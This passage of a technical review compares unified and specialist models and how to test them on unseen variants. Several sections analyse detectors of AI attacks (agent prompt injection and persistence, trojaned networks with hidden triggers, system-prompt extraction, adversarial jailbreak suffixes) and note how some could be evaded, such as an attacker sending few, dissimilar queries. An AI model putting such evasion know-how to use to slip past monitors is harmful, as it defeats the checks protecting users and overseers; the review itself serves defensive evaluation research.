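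Scores also varied a great deal between families. BERT, an older language model that King and colleagues fine-tuned on summaries of the system calls, scored 0.997 on attacks that try to persist across sessions and 0.978 on unwanted file writes, but only 0.606 on prompt injection. The persistence score is uncertain because that family has just 35 attacks. The three kinds of attack in the prompt injection family were also the hardest to detect from system calls in the ordinary test, with average scores of 0.70 to 0.76. Some of them mainly change what the agent writes and leave few distinctive system calls. The family's low held-out score is therefore partly due to weak evidence in the system calls, much as 500 GeV was a hard mass even for a specialist.

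The large models allow a rough comparison between having and not having examples of the tested family. With both kinds of evidence, Qwen3-80B scored 0.842 when its 14 examples covered every family, 0.812 when they left out the tested one, and 0.634 with no examples. Examples that left out the tested family therefore gave about 86% of the gain that examples of every family gave. King and colleagues caution that the two sets of examples also differed in other ways. Even without examples of the tested family, the model had general instructions about what to look for, because the prompt described many types of attack, including silent data theft and resource overload.

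A detector that works on new attacks can still fail on a new agent. King and colleagues recorded another 592 sessions with a different language model running in a different program, and tested on attack families that the detectors had been trained on. XGBoost scored 0.842. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, scored 0.662, although it had reached 0.874 on held-out families with the original agent. They traced TabPFN's low score to one feature, the number of temporary files. The original agent's software created such files in every session, but 57 per cent of the new sessions had none.

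### Generated images with up to 13 generators withheld

For image detectors, the family is usually the program that generated the fake. *UniGADD* (Tomczyk, Aghasanli and Angelov, 2026) used 16 generators, of which eight are generative adversarial networks (GANs), trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones, and eight are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step.

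UniGADD starts from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network with fixed weights that turns each image into a list of numbers. It then learns a projection of these lists in two stages. The first stage sorts the real photographs into clusters of similar images. It pulls the images in each cluster closer together, does the same for the fakes from each generator, and pushes the different groups apart. The second stage tightens the clusters of real photographs and pushes their outlying members away from the centre. An image from an unknown generator should then fall outside the real clusters.

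Tight clusters of real images are not quite enough for detection, because the detector assigns each image to the nearest cluster centre. Suppose an unfamiliar fake lies at distance 5 from the nearest real centre and 6 from the nearest fake one. The detector labels it real, even though it is far from both. Success on unseen generators therefore also depends on how closely they resemble known ones.

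When one generator at a time was withheld from training, UniGADD averaged 94.29 per cent accuracy on the generators it was trained on and 85.53 per cent on the withheld one. A linear classifier on DINOv2's output scored 90.32 and 53.84 per cent. These figures average the accuracy on real and fake images, so guessing gives 50 per cent. UniGADD's recovered gain is 0.78, using the linear classifier as the baseline and UniGADD's accuracy on known generators in place of a target-trained specialist's.

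Tomczyk and colleagues then withheld between 3 and 13 generators at once, choosing ten random sets of each size. The table compares UniGADD with two detectors from 2023, DIRE and one by Ojha, Li and Lee.

| Generators withheld | UniGADD, seen | UniGADD, unseen | Ojha, Li and Lee, unseen | DIRE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.20 | 86.04 | 86.79 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 93.79 | 87.42 | 86.88 | 75.5 |
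| 7 | 93.00 | 89.46 | 83.68 | 74.2 |
| 9 | 91.94 | 83.30 | 83.26 | 73.0 |
| 11 | 90.87 | 84.63 | 72.29 | 72.0 |
| 13 | 91.01 | 70.95 | 55.93 | 67.7 |
| Average | 92.47 | 83.63 | 78.14 | 73.15 |

UniGADD lost 15.09 points on unseen generators between the first row and the last, about half the 30.86 points that the detector by Ojha, Li and Lee lost. In Tomczyk and colleagues' own table, DIRE lost only 8.8 points, which contradicts their description of UniGADD's unseen accuracy as the most stable. UniGADD's advantage is instead its higher accuracy in most rows.

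The average is 83.63 per cent, but accuracy drops sharply to 70.95 per cent in the last row, where only three generators remain in training. If UniGADD still recognised 91 per cent of real photographs there, it would have caught only about half of the unseen fakes.

Other results are hard to reconcile. UniGADD did better with seven generators withheld than with one, and the detector by Ojha, Li and Lee rose from 73.64 per cent with one withheld to 86.79 per cent with three. Less varied training data should not help this much, and the random choice of generators could hardly produce a gap of 13 points. The two tests probably differed in something besides the number of generators withheld.

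Near-copies are a concern here too, because the 16 generators include Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. Withholding only one member of a pair leaves its close relative in training. When N of the 16 are withheld at random, the relative of a withheld generator remains with probability (16 − N)/15, which is 87 per cent for N = 3 and 20 per cent for N = 13. Part of the decline down the table may come from losing these relatives. But a relative in training doesn't guarantee a good result. With only StyleGAN2 withheld, UniGADD scored 82.08 per cent, below its average. Withholding both members of each pair together would show how much relatives matter.

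It is also unclear which part of UniGADD helps with unseen generators. In separate tests of the training losses, the full second stage gave 61.2 per cent on unseen generators, while using either half alone gave 71.4 or 73.0 per cent. All three are far below the main result, and Tomczyk and colleagues don't explain why. The choice of pretrained vision network clearly matters. With one generator withheld, accuracy on it was 68.56 per cent using a small version of DINOv2 and 86.53 per cent using a large version of CLIP.

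### Hidden triggers and over-specialised detectors

The third programme, TrojAI, aimed to detect trojaned neural networks after training. An attacker trains such a network to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a small sticker on a road sign. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the programme, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe it in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

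Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in a network's weights, and others searched for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. Research teams submitted detectors in rounds, and each round had its own collection of clean and trojaned networks. For each network, a detector gave the probability that it was trojaned. The programme scored these probabilities by cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The target was 0.345, which corresponds to a typical p of about 0.71.

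Reese and colleagues distinguish two ways a detector can look better than it is. An over-fitted detector has memorised its training networks and does worse on other networks from the same round. An over-specialised one works throughout its own round but poorly on other types of data. A reserved test set from the same round can reveal over-fitting but not over-specialisation.

To measure over-specialisation, the evaluators ran detectors from image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the networks from all three rounds. They report the losses as heat maps with written descriptions. The table summarises these results for the main teams.

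| Built for | Team | On round 2 | On round 3 | On round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | good | slight success | poor |
| Round 2 | TrinitySRITrojAI | good | slight success | slight success |
| Round 3 | ARM-UCSD | poor | good | poor |
| Round 3 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | good in several versions | good | poor |
| Round 4 | TrinitySRITrojAI | poor | poor | good |
| Round 4 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | good in some versions | fair in some versions | good |

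Reese and colleagues see progress in the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers rows, where later detectors worked on more rounds. But those detectors did well on earlier rounds, whose networks their designers had already seen. Testing detectors on later rounds is a better test of generalisation. No detector built for round 2 did well on round 3 or 4, and no Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detector built for round 3 did well on round 4. One design did come to cover more known types of network, but that doesn't show it would handle the next type.

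The team also submitted several versions, and only some of them worked across rounds. Someone choosing by results on the current round alone might not have picked a version that did.

Over-fitting was a smaller problem. Three early Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submissions for round 4 did very well on the training networks and poorly on the others, but the next version closed much of the gap. Teams could try the test networks repeatedly, but their results there were not much better than on a set held in reserve, so they don't seem to have tuned their detectors to the test. Adapting detectors to another kind of AI was a bigger problem than either. Methods that worked on image networks often failed on language models, and adapting them took considerable work.

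### Near-perfect scores on unseen prompt attacks

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which is designed to protect the hidden instructions that developers give a language model. With one attack family left out of training at a time, AdvGuard caught 99.98 per cent of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms. In ordinary tests on mixed traffic, where the attack types had been included in training, its recall ranged from 91.14 to 100 per cent.

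Unseen attacks should not be easier to catch than familiar ones, so the held-out test was probably easier in some other way. One reason may be that the attack families look alike to the detector. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is above a threshold. A classifier then examines groups of linked queries, using the strength and arrangement of the links but not the words. The four families generate queries by different methods (paraphrasing, numerical optimisation, a trained attack agent and random mutation), but all of them can produce long runs of related queries. A new family that also does this will differ little from the training families in the features the classifier uses.

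AdvGuard's second component is a language model that is trained on a wide range of known leakage attempts and judges each query individually. A leave-one-family-out test has to remove the family from this model's training data as well. A harder test would use an attacker who sends only a few queries, each quite different from the last. The group classifier needs at least 30 linked queries, so only the language model could catch such an attack.

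Settings can make a held-out result hard to interpret as well. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for strings that an attacker appends to a harmful request so that a model will comply. Their detector measures the model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of one) at each point in the prompt. It subtracts the typical uncertainty in the developer's own instructions and divides by its usual spread, which gives a score Z for each token. It then keeps a running total:

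W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k),

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. An occasional uncertain token has little effect, but a long run of them pushes W up. The only quantity fitted to known attacks is h, so leaving out an attack family changes far less than it would for a trained network.

The main results use the standard setting, k = 0. On LLaMA-2-7B, the detector had an F1 score of 0.82, against 0.74 for the best older detector. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks.) On Vicuna-7B, the two were practically tied. For the test with unseen attacks, however, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used k = −0.5, which they describe as outside the classical method. They report the same general trend with this setting.

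Setting k = −0.5 adds 0.5 to W at every token, even when the uncertainty is exactly typical. A harmless prompt of 100 such tokens reaches W = 50, and one of 200 reaches W = 100. An appended string makes a prompt longer, so length alone can raise an attack's score. Good results at k = −0.5 are therefore weak evidence that the standard detector would do well on unseen attacks.

### Recall, false alarms and sets of detectors

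High recall on a new attack says little by itself, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall on every attack there will ever be. Precision depends on false alarms, and also on how rare attacks are:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a),

where π is the share of cases that are attacks, r is the recall and a is the false-alarm rate on harmless cases. In one of AdvGuard's ordinary tests, r was 99.95 per cent and a was 3.40 per cent. If a tenth of the queries are attacks, precision is 77 per cent. If only one query in a hundred is an attack, it falls to 23 per cent, and more than three quarters of the alarms are false.

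Nayan and colleagues describe a mixture with one attack query for every nine harmless ones. These rates would give an F1 of about 87 per cent on that mixture, but the paper reports 98.11, which seems to come from a different one. King and colleagues report average precision for the agent detectors, which is the mean precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. For XGBoost with both kinds of evidence, average precision fell from 0.983 in the ordinary test to 0.797 on held-out families. About 35 per cent of the held-out test sessions were attacks, and average precision would be lower in normal use, where attacks are rarer.

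False alarms also affect the choice between one joint detector and a set of specialists, each trained on one family. For a new attack, nobody knows which specialist to consult, so the simplest rule is to run them all and raise an alarm if any of them does. With m specialists whose errors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − a)^m.

Seven specialists, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, have a combined rate of 6.8 per cent if their false alarms are independent. To reduce the combined rate to 1 per cent, each specialist must have a rate of about 0.14 per cent, which lowers its recall. The combined rate is lower if the specialists raise false alarms on the same harmless cases.

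Whether the set is worth that drawback depends on how the new attack affects the specialists. Suppose the seven specialists' scores on harmless cases are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A simple joint rule adds up the seven scores. The table compares the two rules at the same total false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Effect of the new attack | Recall if any specialist can raise the alarm | Recall if the rule adds up the scores |
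|---|---|---|
| Raises all seven scores by 0.5 | 4.5% | 16% |
| Raises one score by 3 | 51% | 12% |

A set of specialist detectors works well when the new attack strongly resembles one known family. Adding up the specialists' scores works better when the attack slightly resembles many families, because weak signs accumulate. A joint detector trained on all the families could in principle pick up both patterns, but it may suffer from negative transfer.

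Over-specialised detectors raise the set's false-alarm rate further. Suppose a TrojAI detector has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent on its own round, and two detectors built for other rounds each flag half of that round's clean networks at random. If one detector is enough to raise the alarm, the set flags 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 77.5 per cent, of clean networks.

The opposite rule flags a prompt only when two detectors both flag it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran their uncertainty detector first and passed only suspicious prompts to LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text. On 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2 per cent were attacks, LLaMA Guard alone had an F1 of 0.81. The combination scored 0.82 and called LLaMA Guard 42.2 per cent less often, with a threshold chosen for its results on those same prompts. Requiring agreement can lower the number of false alarms but cannot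 raise it. The same is true of recall, because an unseen attack gets through if either detector misses it.

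## Model capacity, training budget and the number of training values

A unified model and a set of specialists are rarely compared under equal conditions. In the crop experiments, for example, the unified model trained on four times as many prompts as each specialist. Whether the unified model or the specialists perform better can depend on the size of the models, the amount of training, and the number of parameter values in the training data.

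### One world model for 26 games

In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained world models of different sizes on 26 Atari video games. The models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and they predict what happens next in a game from past screens, actions and rewards. Kim trained each specialist on one game and each unified model on all 26, using 100,000 recorded steps per game, or about two hours of play.

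In all four games where Kim compares them, the specialists had lower loss on new data than a unified model with the same width and number of layers (24). Kim attributes this negative transfer to the unified model having to divide its capacity among 26 games.

A model with a single weight w shows how negative transfer happens. Suppose the best w is 1 for one task and 3 for another. Two specialists reach zero error, but a model trained on both tasks settles at w = 2 and has a squared error of 1 on each. A second weight that applies to only one of the tasks would remove the conflict, so a larger model can avoid negative transfer if it learns to keep the tasks separate.

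Sharing can still help when data are scarce. Suppose each of two tasks has n noisy observations of its best w, with noise variance 1, and the two best values differ by d. A specialist that averages its own observations has an expected squared error of 1/n. A shared model that averages both tasks' observations has an error of d²/4 + 1/(2n), which is lower whenever d is less than √(2/n). That limit is 0.45 for 10 observations per task and 0.045 for 1,000, so with more data the tasks have to be more alike for sharing to reduce the error. Similarly, the conditioned model in the particle search beat the specialist at the mass with the fewest signal events.

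Kim's comparison gave each model the same number of weights, but this is only one way to make it fair. A transformer with 24 layers of width 512 has about 75 million weights, so 26 specialists have about 2 billion in total, more than the 1.2 billion in Kim's largest unified model. The unified model in the comparison was probably also too small to fit its training data, since Kim found that a unified model with about 100 million weights was too small. The gap between the unified model and the specialists may therefore come from a shortage of weights as much as from any conflict between games. However, Kim concludes that larger unified models have not yet closed the gap.

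Kim trained specialists with 2 to 96 layers. Larger specialists did better on new data in 12 games and worse in six, and in six others size soon stopped mattering. In Pong and Qbert, the loss fell, rose and then fell again as the specialists grew. Amidar, a maze game, was one of the six where larger specialists did worse. Its 8-layer specialist beat the 96-layer one, although both fitted the training data almost perfectly. By contrast, once the unified model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger never raised its loss on any game. Only three unified models were that large, so this result rests on fewer sizes than the results for specialists.

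The unified model also had 26 times as much data in total, which could explain why it didn't overfit. In a preliminary test, Kim kept the total at 100,000 steps. With Amidar alone, the loss on new Amidar data jumped between 12 and 24 layers. When Kim replaced half the steps with data from the shooting game Assault, the loss kept falling up to 48 layers and rose only at 96. Gopher, another game in which large specialists overfit, had a weaker effect. Training on a second game therefore seems to reduce overfitting even without extra data, at least for these two pairs.

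Specialists would probably do better for someone who can choose the best size for each game. Otherwise, a large unified model is safer. Model size affects control as well as prediction. Agents trained inside a 12-layer model of Amidar scored significantly higher in the real game than agents trained inside a 48-layer one. These results don't show how either design would handle a new game, because Kim trained the unified models on every game in the test.

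### Splitting a fixed budget among specialists

Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, compared the designs under a fixed total of 200 million game steps. They used 256 levels from each of two games in Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate each level from a random seed. In one version, a single generalist agent trained on all 256 levels. In the others, each specialist trained on 4, 16 or 64 levels. With four levels each, there were 64 specialists, and each had about 3.1 million steps. Every version therefore averaged about 780,000 steps per level.

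The generalist improved faster at first and then levelled off, while specialists trained on few levels eventually scored higher on those levels. A comparison that stopped early would therefore favour the generalist.

The generalist's early lead comes from skills that all levels share. It can learn to steer from all 200 million steps, but each specialist has to learn this again from its own small portion of them.

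To explain the plateau, Jia and colleagues built a maze in which a long corridor leads to five branches, and an input number tells the agent which branch holds the goal. The generalist quickly learned to go along the corridor, where the number made no difference. It then kept ignoring the number at the junction and always headed for the middle branch. So a conditioned model can receive the parameter value and still behave like a model that never received it. A specialist has only one goal, so it doesn't need the number.

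Jia and colleagues combined the two designs in four steps:

1. Train a generalist on all levels until its average score stops rising.
2. Make many copies of it, and train each copy on a few of the levels where the generalist did worst.
3. Record successful play by these specialists on their own levels, and play by the generalist on the rest.
4. Resume training the generalist on all levels, with an extra term in its loss that favours the recorded actions.

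In the main experiments, 75 specialists trained on four levels each, so they covered 300 of the 1,024 training levels. The table shows average game scores for the plain generalist and the combined method, on the training levels and on 1,000 unseen ones. The combined method's budget includes the specialists' steps.

| Game | Generalist, training levels | Combined, training levels | Generalist, unseen levels | Combined, unseen levels |
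|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 24.6 | 31.1 | 24.3 | 30.0 |
| BossFight | 8.6 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| Chaser | 8.5 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Dodgeball | 13.7 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 14.1 |
| FruitBot | 30.1 | 31.9 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| Plunder | 10.5 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| StarPilot | 39.4 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 48.7 |

The combined method did better on unseen levels in every game. Both agents scored almost as well on unseen levels as on training levels, so the plain generalist's main problem was that it hadn't mastered the training levels. The specialists helped the combined agent master them, and most of the improvement carried over to unseen levels. The gain was smaller with a stronger learning algorithm. On unseen levels of BossFight, the score rose only from 11.1 to 11.6.

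How the generalist learns from the specialists also matters. When it only copied their recorded actions, it scored 22.1 on unseen levels of BigFish, below the plain generalist's 24.3. The specialists may act differently in similar situations, so their recordings can conflict. Yu and colleagues' separately trained robot policies may have conflicted in the same way.

Jia and colleagues didn't test the specialists on unseen levels. With random seeds, there would be no obvious way to choose a specialist for a new level, since seed 2,001 is no more like seed 2,000 than any other seed is. The experiment does show that specialists can improve a unified model, which then works without them.

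*CogFormer* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) makes a different comparison with a fixed budget. Psychologists use mathematical models of decision-making to estimate, for example, how quickly a person gathers evidence before choosing. A neural network trained on simulated people can make these estimates from choices and response times. But a specialist network handles only one model design, and researchers keep changing the design by fixing some coefficients or letting others depend on the experimental conditions. CogFormer is a conditioned model that also receives a grid of 0s and 1s marking which coefficients to estimate.

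Huang and colleagues tested five designs for each of three families of decision models. Each specialist trained on 6.4 million simulations, for a total of 32 million per set of five. CogFormer trained on 32 million simulations with randomly chosen designs. Another version trained on a total of 32 million for all three families. The table shows the typical error of the estimates, on a scale that makes coefficients comparable.

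| Type of decision | Specialists | CogFormer, one family | CogFormer, all three families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| Several options | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.117 |
| A point on a continuous scale | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

The one-family model did only slightly worse than the specialists, with most gaps no larger than about one standard error. Estimates of how coefficients vary together differed more. A classifier distinguished the one-family model's joint estimates from the specialists' with 67 to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Huang and colleagues report that a larger simulation budget narrows this gap.

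CogFormer has six quantities to estimate and three coefficients for each, which gives 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible grids. If all were equally likely, 32 million simulations would provide about 122 per grid, compared with 6.4 million for a specialist. CogFormer could therefore do well only by learning something common to many designs. The test is weaker evidence of generalisation to held-out designs, because random draws during training could have included the five in the benchmark.

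The comparison also depends on how many designs a researcher needs. For a single design, the fair alternative is a specialist trained on all 32 million simulations, five times as many as Huang and colleagues used for each specialist. For 100 designs, the same budget would provide only 320,000 simulations per specialist.

### How many tasks a transformer needs to see

With only a few training values, a unified model may just memorise each one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the number at which a transformer starts to solve new tasks. Each task is a list w of eight numbers, which turns an input x, also of eight numbers, into

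y = w · x + noise.

The transformer receives up to 16 examples of x and y from one task and predicts y for the next x. It isn't given w, and its weights don't change during the test, so it must infer the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of M training tasks from a bell-shaped distribution, trained the transformer only on those, and tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

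They compared it with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the current task is one of the M training tasks. Its estimate of w is an average of the training tasks in which task i has a weighting proportional to

exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²),

where Sᵢ is task i's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the noise variance, 0.25 here. The generalising predictor allows any task from the full distribution. It is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line that pulls the estimate slightly towards 0:

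ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the example inputs, y their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

A case where each task is defined by a single number, w, shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, the new task is w = 2.4, and every example has x = 1 and y = 2.4.

| Examples seen | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.34 |

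As examples accumulate, ridge regression approaches the true value, while the memorising predictor assigns more and more probability to w = 3, the nearest training value.

The memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so training should push the transformer towards it. This happened with up to about 64 tasks. With more tasks, the transformer began to do better than the memorising predictor on new tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorising predictor. Above that threshold, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

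Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. The transformer trained on 32 tasks did no better on these than the memorising predictor, but the one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression. A transformer trained on too few tasks can therefore fail to generalise even to tasks that lie between them.

The number of training tasks needed to generalise depends on the size of the problem and of the model. This threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for lists of eight numbers, 2¹⁵ for lists of 16 and 2¹⁶ for lists of 32, so it grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, probably because it has less room to memorise. Penalising large weights also lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy. Extra capacity can thus reduce negative transfer while raising the threshold.

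These numbers do not apply directly to other families. For example, the crop experiment had only 4 to 16 training crops, but its prompts described each new crop.

### Spread and training time

Many training tasks can still be nearly alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025), the tasks are lists of ten numbers, treated as points on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, with a half-angle ranging from 15 degrees to 180 degrees (the whole sphere). When the half-angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformer did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, it did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noise in the examples, this threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

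The training data covered more of the sphere than the angle suggests. A cap of 120 degrees covers about 94 per cent of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions and 75 per cent in three. Goddard and colleagues found the change near 120 degrees in both, so the change seems to depend on the angle rather than the share of the surface covered.

They then varied the cap and the number of tasks together, across 480 models. With many tasks but a small cap, the transformer generalised only within the cap, and with a large cap but few tasks, it failed on new tasks even inside the cap. It solved new tasks everywhere only when it was trained on many tasks with a large cap. The one benefit of specialising was that transformers trained on small caps beat ordinary least-squares regression on familiar tasks when they had seen only a few examples.

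All of these tasks follow the same kind of linear rule. Goddard and colleagues point to other experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a new distribution, or when the test tasks were orthogonal to the training tasks.

A model can also learn to generalise and later lose the ability. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports this at intermediate numbers of tasks in three settings, including linear regression and guessing the mix of balls in an urn. The paper explains it as a trade-off between loss and complexity, since memorising gives a lower training loss but requires the network to store every task.

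In a simplified version of this account, storing the tasks carries a one-off penalty C and recovers an amount s on each training example, so memorising becomes the better strategy after C/s examples. More tasks raise C. They also lower s, because knowing the list of possible tasks helps less when the list is long. The switch to memorising should therefore come later, and the delay should grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues saw such a trend in their experiments.

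Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences generated by a fixed number of rules. Under each rule, the next of ten possible states depends only on the current one. They found evidence of two thresholds in the number of rules. Below the lower one, the network memorised the rules and never learned to predict sequences from new ones. Between the two, it learned to generalise and later switched to memorising. Above the upper one, it seems to generalise permanently because it can't store all the rules.

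The upper threshold is a hypothesis, since no model can be trained forever. Gibson and colleagues infer it from how long generalisation lasted. This duration grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of rules and K₂ is the upper threshold, so halving the distance to the threshold made generalisation last about four times as long.

Temporary generalisation makes it harder to choose when to stop training. Reserved data from the training tasks would favour the memorising network, because memorising works better on those tasks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe two ways to choose settings, but only a second leave-one-out test within the training values would reveal that generalisation had been lost.

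Recent theory is consistent with the main pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) keeps the total number of prompts fixed and finds that more varied tasks narrow the performance gap between familiar and new tasks. When the model's internal features are fixed, some accuracy on the training tasks is lost. When the model learns its features, the added variety mainly improves performance on new tasks.

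### Mixing and generating weights

Some designs fall between a unified model and a set of specialists. They give each parameter value its own weights, but compute those weights from something that all values share.

The simplest version stores two complete sets of weights, A and B, and mixes them:

W(θ) = (1 − t)A + tB,

where t runs from 0 at the lowest training value of θ to 1 at the highest. At each training step, the program draws a value of θ, mixes the two sets, measures the loss and adjusts both. If t = 0.25, A receives three quarters of the adjustment and B one quarter. The model takes twice the storage of a single network, but once the weights are mixed it runs just as fast.

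The two sets have to train together. Averaging two separately trained specialists can fail even when both are perfect. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute f(x) = x as

1 × max(0, x) + (−1) × max(0, −x).

Another network can have the same two units in the opposite order. The first unit's input weight is then 1 in one network and −1 in the other, so the average is 0. All the other weights also average to 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. Averaging the two networks' outputs instead would give the correct answer.

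Mixing weights linearly doesn't make the output change linearly. If two layers each multiply their input by a number proportional to θ, the output grows as θ², and ten such layers give θ¹⁰. This flexibility is useful inside the training range, where data constrain the output, but it can produce very large errors outside that range. CDLNet, the denoiser whose thresholds grow with the noise, uses a safer form of the same idea because it in effect mixes two sets of thresholds and keeps its other weights fixed.

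A hypernetwork is more general. It takes θ as input and outputs the weights of a second network, which then does the task. A hypernetwork can be too large, however. If the second network has a million weights and the hypernetwork's last hidden layer has 100 units, the hypernetwork's output layer alone has 100 million connections. Designers can reduce this number by generating the weights in pieces, or by generating only a small adjustment to shared weights. GEPS does something similar for physical systems, but it fits its short list of numbers to an example trajectory instead of computing it from a known θ.

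A hypernetwork is a conditioned model, so it also has to generalise to held-out values. The value can also describe the network it generates weights for, such as the number of layers. Asking for a network deeper than any used in training is then extrapolation, because training has not directly tested the weights the hypernetwork produces for the extra layers.

Diffusion models can also generate weights, by removing noise from a list of weights much as they would from an image. Such a model trains on the weights of many finished specialists, each labelled with its value of θ, and then generates a new list for a requested value. This can avoid the averaging problem, because the model can generate one kind of solution without mixing it with another.

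The drawback is that each specialist is only one training example for the diffusion model, however much data it trained on. The order of the hidden units makes learning harder, because a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orders. A diffusion model trained on few specialists might reproduce the nearest one, like the memorising predictor in the regression experiments. A good test would therefore check whether the generated network's outputs match those of a stored specialist.

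## Testing AI systems on unseen variants of a task or threat

Many of the experiments above left questions about held-out values open because they lacked a reference model or had only two or three training runs. Designers can avoid these gaps by planning the test in advance. For example, a company might want one controller for a robot that walks on floors with friction from 0.2 to 1.0 and carries loads of up to 20 kg.

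1. List the parameters that can vary in use, with a range for each ordered parameter and a list of categories for each of the others. Here the parameters are friction and load.
2. Choose the training values and the held-out values before any training, and write them down. If two categories are near-copies of each other, put both on the same side of the split.
3. Hold out separate values for interpolation, extrapolation and recombination, and report the three groups separately. If the robot trains at friction 0.4 and above, these could be friction 0.5, friction 0.2, and a 20 kg load at friction 0.4.
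4. Prepare the four reference models from the opening section, and train the unified model once more with the held-out values included.
5. Report the score at every held-out value, with the worst one beside the mean.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report how much the runs differ.

Writing down the held-out values before testing keeps designers from later picking the ones where the model does well. Even a value chosen honestly can turn out to be easy, as 1000 GeV did in the particle search.

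Evaluators need several reference models because the result can depend on the baseline. In one crop-management test, the unified model recovered 70 per cent of the specialist's gain over doing nothing, but none of its gain over an untrained model. If a specialist for every held-out value costs too much, the company can train them only for the values where the unified model does worst. Comparing those specialists with the unified model would show whether the task is hard for any model or only for the unified one.

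With few trials at each value, the lowest measured success rate is usually below the true rate at that value. Suppose the robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time at all 20 held-out values and the company runs 100 trials at each. Each measured success rate has a standard error of 3 points, so the lowest of the 20 will be about 84 per cent on average, even though all the values are equally hard. The company can correct for this by running new trials at the value that scored lowest and using only those to estimate its success rate.

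### How many values to hold out

Extra trials at a few held-out values say little about other values. If the held-out values are a random sample of those met in use, the standard error of the mean score follows from

SE² = B²/k + W²/(kn),

where k is the number of held-out values and n the number of test cases at each. B is the standard deviation of true accuracy between values, and W is the standard deviation of a single result. Suppose accuracy averages 80 per cent and varies between values with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single result, which is either right or wrong, then has a standard deviation of about 40 points. The table shows three ways to spend 5,000 test cases.

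| Held-out values | Cases at each | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 100 | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 10 | 0.7 points |

With five values, the standard error would still be 4.5 points even with unlimited cases at each, because adding cases doesn't shrink the B²/k term.

The same distinction applies to benchmarks for language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all questions similar to them. Keller and colleagues warn that some common ways of computing benchmark results give invalid estimates of uncertainty.

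A mean can also hide a few values at which the system fails completely. Suppose a share p of the values met in use make the system fail, by a standard set in advance. A randomly drawn value passes with probability 1 − p, so k independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^k. If all k have passed, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

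(1 − p)^k = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Held-out values tested, none failing | 95% upper bound on the failing share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

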